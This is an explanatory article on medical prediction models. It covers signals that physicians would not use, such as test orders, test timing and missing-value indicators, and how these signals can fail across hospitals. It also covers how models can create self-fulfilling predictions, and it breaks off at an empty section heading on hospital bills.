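# Predictive signals in medical machine learning that physicians would not use, and how to test them

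## How physicians reason about disease and how prediction models learn

Clinical prediction models are computer programs that estimate how likely a patient is to have a disease, or to suffer some later event such as death in hospital. Developers usually train them on electronic health records, the digital files of patients' tests, results, drugs, notes and bills. These files describe both the patient's body and what doctors, nurses and billing clerks did, so some models predict well from signals that no physician would give as a reason for a diagnosis, such as how many laboratory tests a patient has had. Some of these signals stop working outside the hospital where the model learned them, while others turn out to reflect something about disease that physicians had overlooked.

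A 58-year-old man arrives at an emergency department with pressure in his chest. The physician orders a test for troponin, a protein that leaks into the blood from injured heart muscle. If the level is high, and higher still in a second sample a few hours later, the physician infers that heart muscle cells are dying now and that, in a man with this pain, the most likely cause is a blocked coronary artery. If both samples are normal, a heart attack is unlikely, and the physician considers causes in the lungs or esophagus.

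A model trained on the hospital's past records can use a troponin order to help predict a heart attack, even before the result is available. Emergency physicians order the test for patients they are worried about, and rarely for someone with a sprained ankle, so patients with an order have more heart attacks than others in the waiting room. The order is predictive even though it doesn't affect the heart and gives the physician who placed it no new information.

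### How physicians reach a diagnosis

In the 1970s, the psychologist Arthur Elstein and colleagues videotaped physicians as they examined actors trained to play patients. This work led to an account of diagnosis as hypothesis testing. According to *Clinical problem solving and diagnostic decision making* (Elstein and Schwarz, 2002), a physician with a hard case forms a few hypotheses early on, works out what other findings to expect if each were true, and looks for them. Ordering tests is part of this search. Clinicians interviewed for *Understanding the processes involved in sepsis recognition across clinical contexts*, a study of how staff notice a life-threatening response to infection, described sending off urine and blood samples and ticking explanations off a list as the results came back. A test order therefore carries information about what the physician suspected.

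Bayes's theorem gives the ideal form of this process. Suppose a physician puts the chance of a heart attack at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, before a troponin test. If a high troponin is ten times as common in people having a heart attack as in people who are not (a likelihood ratio of 10), a high result raises the odds to 10 to 4, a probability of about 71%. Elstein and Schwarz thought that probably only a minority of physicians used the theorem in daily practice.

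Hypothesis testing explained less about expertise than researchers had hoped, because medical students do it too. According to the review *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research*, experts differed from novices in the quality of their hypotheses, and a physician's success on one case did not predict success on the next. The evaluator Christine McGuire doubted that physicians' early guesses were hypotheses. *Problem solving skills versus knowledge acquisition*, a history of the dispute, quotes her objection that labels which "pop" into a clinician's head within moments look more like pattern-matching.

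A second line of research looked at what physicians know about disease mechanisms. Kuipers and Kassirer (1984), in *Causal Reasoning in Medicine*, had physicians and students think aloud over a one-page summary of a patient with nephrotic syndrome, a kidney disorder, and published a close analysis of one second-year resident. In this disorder, the damaged kidney leaks protein into the urine. Blood with less protein holds less water, so water seeps into the tissues. The kidney responds to the reduced blood volume by retaining salt, and water with it, and the legs and face swell. The resident correctly explained the seepage in terms of rising and falling pressures and flows, without using numbers.

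The patient in the summary had no swelling because a low-salt diet had left the kidney little salt to retain. This would puzzle someone who knows only that nephrotic patients swell, but someone who knows the causal chain can see that the diet interrupted it at salt retention. However, participants at every level explained poorly where the pressures themselves come from.

Experienced physicians seldom work through such chains. *A Cognitive Perspective on Medical Expertise* (Schmidt, Norman and Boshuizen, 1990) proposed that they rely instead on "illness scripts", stored descriptions of typical or actual patients that contain much about how a disease presents and in whom, but little about its causes. *On Acquiring Expertise in Medicine* (Schmidt and Boshuizen, 1993) set out the evidence. Fourth-year students who were asked to explain a case of acute bacterial endocarditis, an infection of the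 heart's lining and valves, tried to account for almost every detail from basic physiology. Specialists in internal medicine used a few condensed concepts and did not mention bacteria. In a later experiment, students recalled more of the case when they first had three and a half minutes, rather than thirty seconds, to call up what they knew about the disease. The extra time made no difference to the specialists' recall.

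Experts seem to retain their causal knowledge. In a study of twenty people reasoning about acute pancreatitis, Schmidt and Boshuizen compared what each person said while diagnosing with the physiological explanation they gave afterwards. The two overlapped by 14.9% among novices and 56.2% among experts, which suggests that experts' abbreviated clinical reasoning remains connected to the underlying mechanisms. Twenty people and one disease are limited evidence for a general theory, but the result fits the other studies.

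Physicians, like models, rely heavily on associations picked up from past cases, and the two differ in degree. Elstein and Schwarz list several predictable errors that physicians make: overrating diseases that are easy to remember, neglecting how rare a disease is when the patient resembles the textbook picture, sticking too close to a first estimate, and giving more weight to whatever they heard last. Even the location of a rash sways the diagnosis when it should be irrelevant. How often such errors happen in practice was not known, and Elstein and Schwarz believed that expert reasoning is very likely right in most cases. Physicians can also fall back on the mechanism of the disease when the script fails, as it would for the nephrotic patient without swelling.

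### How a supervised model learns

A supervised model starts from a table of past patients, one to a row. Most of the columns hold inputs: age, blood pressure, troponin level, whether anyone ordered troponin. One column holds the label, which is 1 if the patient turned out to have had a heart attack and 0 otherwise. The model itself is a formula with adjustable numbers, or weights, that turns a row of inputs into a probability p. Training consists of adjusting the weights until the probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible on average. A common measure of the misfit is the log loss:

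average loss = −(1/n) Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

Here n is the number of patients and y is the label. If the model predicted a 90% chance of a heart attack for a patient who had one, that patient adds 0.11 to the sum. If it predicted 10%, the patient adds 2.30, so confident mistakes add the most to the sum.

The simplest model of this type is logistic regression. At each step of basic training, the computer shifts the weight on an input in proportion to the average of (y − p)x, where x is the value of that input. That expression depends only on the model's current errors and the numbers in the column, so it does not account for what the column means or whether changing x would change the outcome. If a developer relabeled "troponin level" as "hospital floor number" and kept the figures, training would arrive at the same weights. Deep neural networks have far more weights, but developers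 generally fit them by reducing a similar average error. Reducing that error does not by itself distinguish a cause from something that merely accompanies it, though a developer can delete a suspect column or add constraints by hand.

In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 emergency patients have a troponin order, and 30 of those 200 are having a heart attack. Among the other 800, 4 are. A model whose only input is whether troponin was ordered has the smallest loss when it predicts the observed rates, 15% for patients with an order and 0.5% for everyone else.

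### Two measures of a good prediction

Researchers most often judge such models by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who does not, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. Suppose a model assigns risks of 0.8 and 0.3 to two patients with heart attacks, and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 to three patients without. Of the six possible pairs with one patient from each group, the model ranks five correctly. It misranks only the pair with risks of 0.3 and 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

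If the model halved all five risks, the order and the AUROC would stay the same, but a physician who relied on the numbers would be badly misled. Calibration measures how closely predicted risks match observed rates. If 100 patients each receive a predicted risk of 20% and about 20 have heart attacks, the model is well calibrated at that level. If only 10 do, it overstates the risk twofold.

The one-input model above does well on both measures, even though it uses no information about anyone's blood. Its AUROC is 0.85, and its calibration on those 1,000 patients is perfect because its predictions are the observed rates. Neither measure shows what a prediction is based on, at least when the test patients come from the same place as the training patients.

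### Where a signal comes from

The information in a medical record comes from three sources. A physiological signal, such as the troponin level, comes from the patient's body. A care-process signal, such as the order for a troponin test, comes from what clinicians or hospitals do. Statisticians use the term "informative presence" when the existence of a measurement in the record is informative about the patient, whatever its value. A recording artefact comes from how someone captured the data and happens to correlate with the outcome. For example, a dataset might pool records from a heart centre, whose laboratory reports troponin to three decimal places, and a small clinic, whose laboratory reports it to one. Because heart attacks are more common at the heart centre, the number of decimal places predicts them.

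A single signal can reflect both the patient's physiology and the care process. A troponin order is a care-process signal, but the physician placed it after seeing a grey, sweating man, and the order is the only trace in the record of some of what the physician saw. The troponin level is a physiological signal, but it is available only for patients whose physicians ordered the test. Sorting signals by source is a first step towards judging them, but a physiological signal is not necessarily a cause of the disease, because many blood values rise and fall with a disease without contributing to it.

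### Clinical versus statistical prediction

The best argument against discarding every signal that a physician would not use comes from an old body of research on whether experts or formulas predict better from the same facts. The psychologist Paul Meehl brought this research together in a 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*.

One of the earliest comparisons concerned parole. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored Illinois prisoners by counting how many of 21 factors were in their favour, without weighting them. According to the extracts collected in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, two prison psychiatrists did slightly better than the count when they predicted success (85% and 80% correct, against 76%) and much worse when they predicted failure (30% and 51%, against 69%). The psychiatrists could also leave out doubtful cases, whereas the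 count covered every prisoner. Meehl found 16 to 20 such studies, depending on how strictly he chose them, and the statistical method was roughly equal or better in all but one. Nearly all the predictions concerned success in training, return to crime or recovery from psychosis, and he thought it too early to generalise broadly.

Four decades later, a larger body of evidence supported the same conclusion. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reported on 136 studies of health and human behaviour. Formulas were more accurate in 64 studies, clinicians were more accurate in 8, and the two were roughly equal in the other 64, where a difference counted only if it was at least about as large as 60% correct versus 50%. The full meta-analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove,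 Zald and colleagues), found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average.

Clinicians object that they notice things a formula leaves out. In Meehl's example, an equation gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday, but the professor has just broken a leg and is in a hip cast, so anyone would overrule the equation. Grove and Meehl reply that clinicians and formulas are equally accurate where they agree, so clinicians would be more accurate overall if they were usually right when they disagreed. Clinicians are not more accurate overall, so their departures from the formula must tend to be mistakes. This holds for disagreements taken together, but clinicians might still do well in the few cases where they spot something as decisive as the broken leg, with those successes outweighed by errors in the many cases where they merely weigh the same facts inconsistently.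 Grove and Meehl concede this, and knew of no study that had tested it.

Evidence from medical diagnosis is less favourable to formulas. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) covers 31 studies that compared scoring rules with physicians' judgment in the same patients, mostly for blood clots, throat infections and fractures. In 36 of 46 comparisons, the rules and the physicians missed a similar share of cases. The rules missed more in 8 and fewer in 2, and in those 2 they also produced more false alarms. In a typical result, Kabrhel and colleagues studied 7,940 emergency patients with a possible clot in the lung. Physicians judged 68% of them to be at low risk, and 3.1% of that group had a clot. The standard score rated 69% as low risk, and 3.2% of that group had a clot. Most of the 31 studies had weaknesses in design,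 and at least one recurring weakness would have biased the results in favour of the rules.

The two reviews are more similar than they first appear, since half of the studies in the larger one were also ties. Grove and Meehl count ties in the formula's favor because a formula is cheaper, but that argument is weaker in an emergency department, where a physician will examine the patient anyway. The reviews suggest that formulas seldom do worse than clinicians and often do better, most clearly outside bedside diagnosis. This is enough to show that a physician's sense of which facts matter, and how much, is not a reliable way to choose predictors.

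In 1941 the psychologist Wittman predicted how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy from a 30-item scale, many of whose items were psychiatrists' own impressions. Grove and Meehl report that the scale correctly predicted the outcome for 90% of the patients who went into remission, while the psychiatric staff did so for 52%. Clinicians' judgments can therefore be excellent inputs to a formula even when the same clinicians combine them badly. A test order is also a clinician's judgment, so the study is directly relevant to care-process signals.

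However, this research does not justify trusting every odd predictor. The formula had no information that the clinician lacked in any of the 136 studies, so they compared ways of combining familiar facts and did not test signals that clinicians could not see or would not consider. Grove and Meehl also expected formulas to work well in new settings. They argued that if a formula beats clinicians by 20% in several places, it could lose 10% in a new clinic and still do better than the clinicians there. That holds when a predictor means roughly the same thing everywhere, as age or a previous conviction does. But the meaning of a troponin order depends on local physicians' habits, which can differ considerably between two hospitals with identical patients.

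## Why the number of tests ordered predicts outcomes, and when it stops doing so

A causal diagram shows how doctors' habits give a test order its meaning. In such a diagram, an arrow from one thing to another means that changing the first would change the second:

- severity of illness → doctor's suspicion
- doctor's suspicion → test orders
- doctor's suspicion → treatment
- severity of illness → death or survival
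- treatment → death or survival

Severe illness produces signs, such as confusion or fast breathing, that lead a doctor to suspect something dangerous. The doctor then orders tests and often starts treatment. Whether the patient survives depends on how ill they were and on the treatment.

Severe illness leads doctors to order more tests and also makes death more likely. Severity is therefore a confounder, a common cause that makes test orders and death correlate although neither causes the other. Medical records have no column for severity itself, but the number of orders is a useful stand-in because it reflects what the doctor noticed at the bedside.

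A diagram of a real hospital often needs one more arrow, from test orders to treatment, because a test can reveal a problem that doctors then treat. The example below omits that arrow by assuming that the tests don't change what doctors do.

### Two hospitals with the same patients

Hospital A has 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are severely ill. Under the usual treatment, 20% of the severely ill and 1% of the others die. Doctors order five or more tests for 80% of the severely ill and 10% of the others.

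| Tests ordered | Severely ill | Others | Expected deaths | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five or more | 80 | 90 | 16 + 0.9 = 16.9 | 9.9% |
| Fewer than five | 20 | 810 | 4 + 8.1 = 12.1 | 1.5% |
| All patients | 100 | 900 | 29 | 2.9% |

A model whose only input is whether a patient had five or more tests would learn to predict a 9.9% risk of death for patients who did and 1.5% for those who didn't. It would be perfectly calibrated in Hospital A, with an AUROC of about 0.71. But 20% of severely ill patients die, compared with 1% of the others, regardless of how many tests they had, so the count would add nothing to the prediction for someone who already knew how ill each patient was.

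Hospital B has the same mix of patients and treats them the same way, but it gives everyone the same large panel of tests on arrival. The model now predicts a 9.9% risk for every patient, or about 99 deaths, but only 29 patients (2.9%) die. Since all the scores are tied, the AUROC falls to 0.5. The doctors in Hospital B may be just as good at spotting severe illness, but their suspicions no longer affect the number of tests.

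Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, give a formula that separates the two things an order count depends on. If severity affects orders only through suspicion, as in the diagram, then:

P(many tests | severe) − P(many tests | not severe) = [P(many tests | suspicion) − P(many tests | no suspicion)] × [P(suspicion | severe) − P(suspicion | not severe)]

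In Hospital A the left side is 80% minus 10%, or 70 percentage points. The first bracket on the right measures how much more testing doctors order when they are suspicious, and it is zero in Hospital B. The second measures how well their suspicion identifies the severely ill. If either is zero, the count carries no information about severity.

The second bracket can change unnoticed. In another example from Yang and colleagues, two groups of clinicians each see equal numbers of patients with and without some condition, and order a test whenever they suspect it. One group is right 90% of the time and the other 60%. A model trained on an equal mix of their patients will estimate a 75% chance of the condition whenever a test is ordered, which is too low for the first group and too high for the second.

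For the less reliable group, the model's Brier score (the average squared gap between prediction and outcome, where lower is better) is 0.2625. This is worse than the 0.25 it would score by predicting 50% for everyone, which requires no information about the patients. Both groups order the test for exactly half of their patients, so a hospital that tracked only the number of orders would see no difference between them.

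### Prediction and intervention

Statisticians write P(Y|X) for the probability of an outcome Y among patients who happen to have X, and P(Y|do(X)) for the probability of Y if someone gave everyone X. In Hospital A, P(death | many tests) is 9.9%. P(death | do(many tests)) is the average of the death rates at each level of severity, weighted by how common that level is among all patients: 0.10 × 20% + 0.90 × 1% = 2.9%. P(death | do(few tests)) is also 2.9%.

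A model of P(Y|X) failed at Hospital B because the hospital in effect carried out the intervention do(many tests). If the managers of Hospital A capped orders at four per patient, the model would predict about 15 deaths rather than 29. But 29 patients would still die, or more if some of the cancelled tests would have revealed treatable problems.

A ward manager who wants to know which patients are likely to die if care continues as before needs P(Y|X), while a doctor deciding whether to start or stop a drug needs P(Y|do(X)), once with the drug and once without it. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) calls the first kind of estimate a risk "under current care" and the second a "potential risk".

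One of their examples is PREDICT, a model of five-year cardiovascular risk based on more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes, takes blood-pressure drugs and has a systolic pressure of 120, the model gives a risk of 15%. Changing the drug entry to "no" lowers the estimate to 11%, but this doesn't mean she should stop taking the drugs. Doctors prescribe them to people with a history of high blood pressure, which raises cardiovascular risk. The model has no input for that history, so the drug entry stands in for it, much as the order count stands in for severity. Training the model only on people who don't take the drugs would not help, because it would again give about 11%, the risk of a healthier group.

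Adding inputs can introduce errors. In an analysis of more than 17 million British adults, smokers appeared less likely than non-smokers to die of COVID-19. The model also included respiratory disease, one of the ways smoking kills, so it attributed part of smoking's harm to the disease. The researchers had warned against interpreting the result causally, but van Geloven and colleagues report that French policymakers nearly left smokers out of measures to shield vulnerable people.

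### Informative presence and missing-value indicators

Informative presence covers much more than order counts. *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems* (Groenwold, 2020) gives the example of cholesterol in general practice. A general practitioner who thinks a patient's cardiovascular risk is low may not measure their cholesterol, so patients with no measurement can have a better outlook than patients with one, whatever the result.

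In *Informative presence and observation in routine health data*, Sisk, Lin and colleagues (2020) use a separate term, "informative observation", when the timing or frequency of measurements is informative. They show two patients in intensive care, and the one with high and unstable blood sugar had it measured far more often. They also cite Agniel and colleagues, who found that the timing of a laboratory test predicted death better than its result did.

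Most models need a value in every column, so developers have to do something about the blanks. They can fill each one with an estimate, which is called imputation. They can also add a missing-value indicator, an extra column that records whether anyone took the measurement. In a logistic regression this gives:

log[p / (1 − p)] = β₀ + β₁X + β₂Z + γR

Here p is the predicted risk, X is the cholesterol level (or a filler value if it wasn't measured), Z is an input known for everyone, such as age, and R is 1 if there is a cholesterol measurement and 0 if there isn't. The weight γ is learned in training and captures how much the existence of a measurement shifts the prediction. A developer can also replace R with the number of measurements. Sisk and colleagues reviewed 36 articles on such methods, 24 of which used indicators or summaries of this kind.

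Missing-value indicators can improve accuracy only slightly. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (Gao, Albu and colleagues, 2025) covers 30,862 periods in which patients at a Belgian hospital had a catheter in a large vein. The models predicted which patients would develop a bloodstream infection within seven days. The AUROC was 0.782 with missing-value indicators, 0.776 when blanks were filled with the median or most common value, and 0.768 when they were estimated by regression. The test patients came from the same hospital and the same two years as the training patients, so test-ordering habits had little opportunity to change.

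A missing-value indicator is useful only while a blank continues to imply the same thing about the patient. Gao and colleagues point out that nurses may record nothing after a routine check that finds no problem. If managers required them to tick a box for every check, a blank would no longer suggest that the patient was well. After 2017, doctors at the Belgian hospital rarely ordered ciclosporin, one of the model's inputs.

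Groenwold simulated 20,000 patients to see how much such changes could matter. The outcome depended on two risk factors, one of which was never recorded. The other was measured in about half of the patients, more often in those at high risk. Groenwold trained a model with a missing-value indicator on these patients and applied it to 20,000 new ones under four measurement habits.

| Who gets measured when the model is in use | AUROC | Average error in predicted risk |
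|---|---|---|
| The same kinds of patients as before | 0.699 | almost none |
| Everyone | 0.663 | about 10 points too high |
| A random half | 0.541 | about 2 points too low |
| Nobody | 0.500 | about 15 points too low |

Under the original measurement habits, this model did better than one trained and tested with no blanks, which had an AUROC of 0.663. The pattern of blanks contained information about the unrecorded risk factor, just as a doctor's choice of tests contains information about how a patient looks. When measurement became random, relying on that pattern made the model's predictions worse. The size of these effects depends on the numbers Groenwold chose, so the results illustrate the mechanism but don't show how large the losses are in practice.

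According to *Imputation and Missing Indicators for Handling Missing Longitudinal Data*, researchers still disagree about whether clinical models should use missing-value indicators. A sensible compromise is to decide separately for each input. *Protocol for development and validation of postpartum cardiovascular disease (CVD) risk prediction* describes a plan to do this in a model of heart disease after pregnancy. The developers would use indicators only for inputs where they expected missing values to be informative when doctors used the model, and would impute missing training values for inputs they expected to be complete in use.

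### The case for using clinicians' judgment

Sisk and colleagues argue that researchers should regard informative presence as an opportunity. Much of the statistical literature treats it as a nuisance because it biases estimates of cause and effect, but a model can predict well without those estimates if its inputs are associated with the outcome. Clinicians' judgment can be an excellent input, as Wittman's schizophrenia scale showed. Discarding such information makes predictions worse, which can harm patients.

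The signal of a doctor's suspicion is also hard to remove from the data. Deleting the order counts leaves the test results, which exist only where a doctor ordered the test. Yang and colleagues point out that suspicion can also prompt physiological measurements.

Sisk and colleagues see no problem with transfer when a model is used in the setting where it was developed. In Hospital A, patients with many tests make up 17% of patients but 58% of deaths. A manager deciding where to put extra nurses tonight can use that fact without knowing why it is true, as long as doctors still order tests as they did last month.

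Talarico, McIsaac and colleagues (2026), in *A methodological framework to account for missing laboratory data*, used the same kind of information to estimate the one-year risk of death for more than 10.5 million adults in Ontario. They started with national life tables and updated the risks using whether doctors had ordered each of 24 laboratory tests and, if so, the result. The final AUROC was 0.911. Much of that probably reflects age, which is a strong predictor of death in any adult population. Still, it is reasonable to use test orders to estimate risk across a province, because nobody relies on the estimate to find illnesses that doctors have missed.

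The case for using order counts is weaker in risk adjustment, where analysts compare hospitals' death rates after allowing for how ill their patients were. Order counts can help if the hospitals have similar ordering habits. But if analysts used Hospital A's model to judge Hospital B, they would expect 99 deaths, find 29 and conclude that Hospital B was giving extraordinary care. A hospital could also improve its standing by ordering more tests.

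A prediction's usefulness also depends on who receives it. Yang and colleagues prove that if orders carry no information about the outcome beyond the doctor's suspicion and the model's other inputs, the model's output adds nothing for someone who already knows both. The score is informative to the ward manager, who doesn't know what each doctor suspects, but not to the doctor who placed the orders, if that doctor also knows the other inputs.

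The approach is weakest for early warning. In Hospital A, 20 severely ill patients had few tests, in many cases presumably because their doctors had not recognised how ill they were. Their risk of death is 20%, but the model predicts 1.5%, so the patients who would benefit most from a warning would get a low risk score.

### Four problems that are easy to confuse

Yang and colleagues distinguish four problems that researchers often treat as one. Consider a woman recovering from surgery. At noon her doctor suspects an infection and orders blood cultures, and at 12:30 p.m. she receives antibiotics. A model issues a sepsis alert at 1 p.m., and her record meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 5 p.m. The culture results arrive the next day, and a clerk enters a diagnosis code after the patient goes home.

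Temporal leakage is the use of information that would not have been available at the moment of prediction. A developer who tests the model on old records would introduce it by using the culture results or the diagnosis code to make the 1 p.m. prediction. Results from samples taken before 1 p.m. can also leak, because a laboratory may not report a sample taken at 12.30 until 2 p.m. The developer can prevent this by reconstructing the record exactly as staff could have seen it at 1 p.m.

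The culture order passes that check because it was in the record at noon, but it still reflects a doctor's existing suspicion of infection. That is harmless if the hospital wants to rank patients whom doctors already suspect of having an infection, but the order can't help warn the hospital before anyone suspects one, because it does not exist at 11 a.m.

A model can look excellent while doing nothing but repeating the doctor. Yang and colleagues imagine a doctor whose suspicion is always correct and a model that reads the resulting order shortly afterwards. The model has an AUROC of 1.0. In the woman's case, its alert also comes four hours before the recorded sepsis, but the interval has two parts:

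time from alert to recorded sepsis = time from alert to order + time from order to recorded sepsis

4 hours = −1 hour + 5 hours

The minus sign means the alert came an hour after the doctor acted. If the patient's record had not met the criteria until 8 p.m., the apparent warning time would have been seven hours, even though the model was no better. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend testing early-warning models on predictions made before a recognition proxy. This is a recorded event, such as a culture order, that researchers take as a sign that a clinician suspected the condition.

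Clinicians' actions can also define the outcome. If a developer counts a patient as having sepsis from the first dose of antibiotics, the model learns to predict prescribing. A patient whose sepsis nobody noticed counts as a patient without it, and deleting every order from the model's inputs doesn't correct that label. A pharmacy might have good reason to predict antibiotic use, but a developer who claims to detect sepsis needs an assessment of the patient that doesn't depend on what the doctors did next.

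Finally, treatment can alter the outcome. If the antibiotics save the woman, a model trained to predict death will learn that patients like her usually survive, which may be true only of patients who get antibiotics that quickly. This can make a dangerous condition look safe, as when a pneumonia model rated patients with asthma, who had probably received intensive care, as low risk.

van Geloven and colleagues find this problem in models that doctors already use or that researchers intend for treatment decisions. British doctors use QRISK3, a model of ten-year cardiovascular risk, to help decide who should take statins. Its developers ignored statins that people started during the follow-up period, so a patient may have a low score because similar people later took the drug. They also describe a review of 58 studies of ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. All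 58 covered only patients who had received ECMO, although 11 explicitly aimed to help doctors decide whom to put on it.

To solve this problem, developers have to state which treatment a prediction assumes. They then need a randomised trial, or observational data that let them adjust for why doctors treated some patients and not others. Using correct timestamps or removing orders from the inputs does not solve it.

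### When a model changes the behaviour it learned from

Even a model used in only one hospital can change the doctors' testing habits it depends on. Groenwold calls this "the curse of knowing". Once doctors learn that a cholesterol measurement is informative, they may start measuring cholesterol in patients they would not have tested before, which makes the existence of a measurement less informative. Groenwold expects this to happen more with a printed score chart, where doctors can see the inputs, than with a program inside the record system.

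Models that update their predictions throughout the day can create a faster feedback loop. Suppose a patient in Hospital A has had four tests and a cautious new doctor orders a fifth. The predicted risk jumps from 1.5% to 9.9%, although nothing about the patient has changed. A colleague sees the higher score and orders closer monitoring. If the model also counted measurements, this would raise the score again. Sisk and colleagues suggest that developers could model the effect of earlier predictions or use causal methods to account for it.

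Predictions can also change what happens to patients. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as a prediction that somehow brings about its own truth. Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen (2025), in *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions*, discuss such effects as "performative prediction" and call for more work on managing them. In medicine, a prediction that leads to a patient being harmed can make the model look more accurate.

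van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some patients the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, and it stops treating patients with a poor forecast. Those patients have fast-growing tumours, which respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones do. The hospital has therefore withdrawn treatment from the people who benefited from it.

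Suppose that 70 of 100 patients with slow-growing tumours survive six months with or without radiotherapy, and that of another 100 with fast-growing tumours, 50 survive with radiotherapy and 30 without it. Under the old policy, the fast-growing group received radiotherapy and the model's AUROC was 0.60. Under the new policy, that group does not receive it and the AUROC is 0.70. The model now separates survivors from non-survivors better because 20 more patients in the fast-growing group die, which widens the gap between the two groups' survival rates.

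Conversely, a model's AUROC can fall because the model helps patients. Suppose 100 people have a 30% risk of a heart attack and another 100 have a 10% risk, and nobody takes a preventive drug. A hospital uses a model to find the first group and gives them the drug, which halves their risk to 15%. There are 15 fewer heart attacks, but the two groups' risks are now closer together, so the AUROC falls from 0.66 to 0.56. If the hospital judged the model by its AUROC, it might withdraw it.

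A calibration check, by contrast, would detect the change in the radiotherapy example, because the model still predicts 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours when only 30% now survive. It would also detect the change in the heart-attack example, which was beneficial. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that was well calibrated before deployment stays so afterwards only if it changed no one's treatment, or changed it only where treatment has no effect. Poor calibration after deployment can therefore be a sign that a model has changed outcomes, for better or worse. Retraining would hide that sign. A new radiotherapy model would correctly predict 30% survival, and the hospital would go on withholding treatment.

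These proofs cover one treatment and one yes-or-no patient characteristic, and they assume that the mix of patients stays the same and that the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one. Real treatment policies are more complex, and van Amsterdam and colleagues leave them to future work. In their simulations, however, harmful models could keep or improve their AUROC without extreme treatment effects, sometimes gaining more than 0.1.

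Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster-randomised trial to test whether a model helps patients. In such a trial, researchers randomly choose which caregivers have access to the model, then compare outcomes for patients whose caregivers have access with outcomes for those whose caregivers don't. Comparing outcomes before and after a model's introduction gives weaker evidence, because other policies may have changed over the same period.

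## Record studies that compare test orders with test results

Researchers have used two methods to measure how much prediction models gain from care-process signals in real records. They either train a model on test orders without the results and measure how well it predicts, or remove the orders from a full model and measure how much worse it predicts. On the same patients, orders can look almost as informative as results by the first method and nearly worthless by the second. This difference explains much of the apparent conflict between published studies.

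### What the timing of a blood test reveals

*Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) analysed the records of 669,452 patients who attended two large Boston hospitals in the year from July 2005. The outcome was whether the record still listed the patient as alive three years after that year ended, which it did for 95.0% of patients. The study covered all 272 laboratory tests, excluding HIV tests, that had numeric results and that doctors had ordered for at least 1,000 patients that year.

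In the first experiment, a model for each test predicted survival from the patient's age, sex and race and whether the patient had had the test, without using the result. Whether a patient had had the test was associated with survival for 233 of the 272 tests (86%), even at a strict threshold that accounted for the number of comparisons. For 211 of these tests, patients who had the test were more likely to die, and blood gas tests had some of the strongest associations. For the other 22, patients who had the test were more likely to live. These included cholesterol and prostate cancer tests, which doctors at the two hospitals typically ordered at routine check-ups.

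Agniel and colleagues did not compare how well a test's order and its result predicted survival, so the figure of 233 is not a count of tests whose order predicted better. That comparison would be hard to make because patients without an order have no result.

The second experiment compared test results with the timing of the test. It used only patients who had the test in question, and picked one of each patient's tests at random. The result data were the value and any laboratory flag marking it as high or low. The timing data were the hour, the day of the week, whether the patient had had the same test before and, if so, how long ago.

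Agniel and colleagues built models from pairs of consecutive tests for 210 of the 272 test types. For 36 of these, neither timing nor results predicted survival better than age, sex and race did. Timing predicted survival better than results did for 118 (68%) of the remaining 174. The most useful single predictor was the interval since the previous test for 76 of the 210 types, the value of the result for 56 and the hour of day for 47. When the researchers repeated the analysis for readmission within 30 days, timing predicted better than results did for 56 of 70 tests.

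One example is the white blood cell count, which normally lies between about 4,000 and 10,000 cells per microlitre of blood. Infection or leukaemia can raise it, and bone marrow failure or cancer treatment can lower it. Three-year survival was 94.3% among patients with a normal count, 86.7% with a low count and 87.9% with a high count, so the result is clearly related to survival. But patients with a normal count from a test done at an unusual time often did no better than patients with an abnormal count from a test done at an ordinary time, and sometimes did much worse.

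| Unusual time v ordinary time | Normal count, unusual time | Low count, ordinary time | High count, ordinary time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 a.m. v 4 p.m. | 85.4% | 93.0% | 91.4% |
| Sunday v Wednesday | 87.8% | 87.4% | 88.8% |
| Under a day v at least a year since the last count | 78.9% | 97.4% | 95.3% |

*Three-year survival by white blood cell count and time of test.*

Doctors seldom order a blood count at 4 a.m. for someone who seems well, so the hour of a test, like the number of tests ordered, partly reflects what the doctor noticed at the bedside. The hour also separates inpatients from clinic patients, because most early-morning tests are done on inpatients. Agniel and colleagues adjusted for the setting and found that it explained some, but not all, of the link between hour and survival.

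The timing of tests can also reflect their results. A doctor who gets a worrying result is likely to repeat the test soon, so a short interval suggests that the earlier result was abnormal. Agniel and colleagues note that researchers with insurance claims, which list tests but not their results, could use short intervals to guess which results were abnormal. The most successful timing variable in their study therefore partly reflected patients' physiology.

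The models were deliberately simple, and each used only one type of test. A white cell count is a weak predictor of whether someone will be alive in three years, so timing could outperform it without being a strong predictor itself. The study does not show that timing would outperform a full set of results combined with diagnoses and drugs. For 127 of the 210 tests, the model with both timing and results did best, which suggests that each usually adds information the other lacks.

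Some blood values also rise and fall over the day for biological reasons, so the hour of a test isn't purely a care-process signal. The hospitals identified deaths mainly by matching patients to a national death file, which misses some deaths. Agniel and colleagues warned that a model like theirs might be useful only at the two hospitals where they had built it.

### Predicting from a hospital bill

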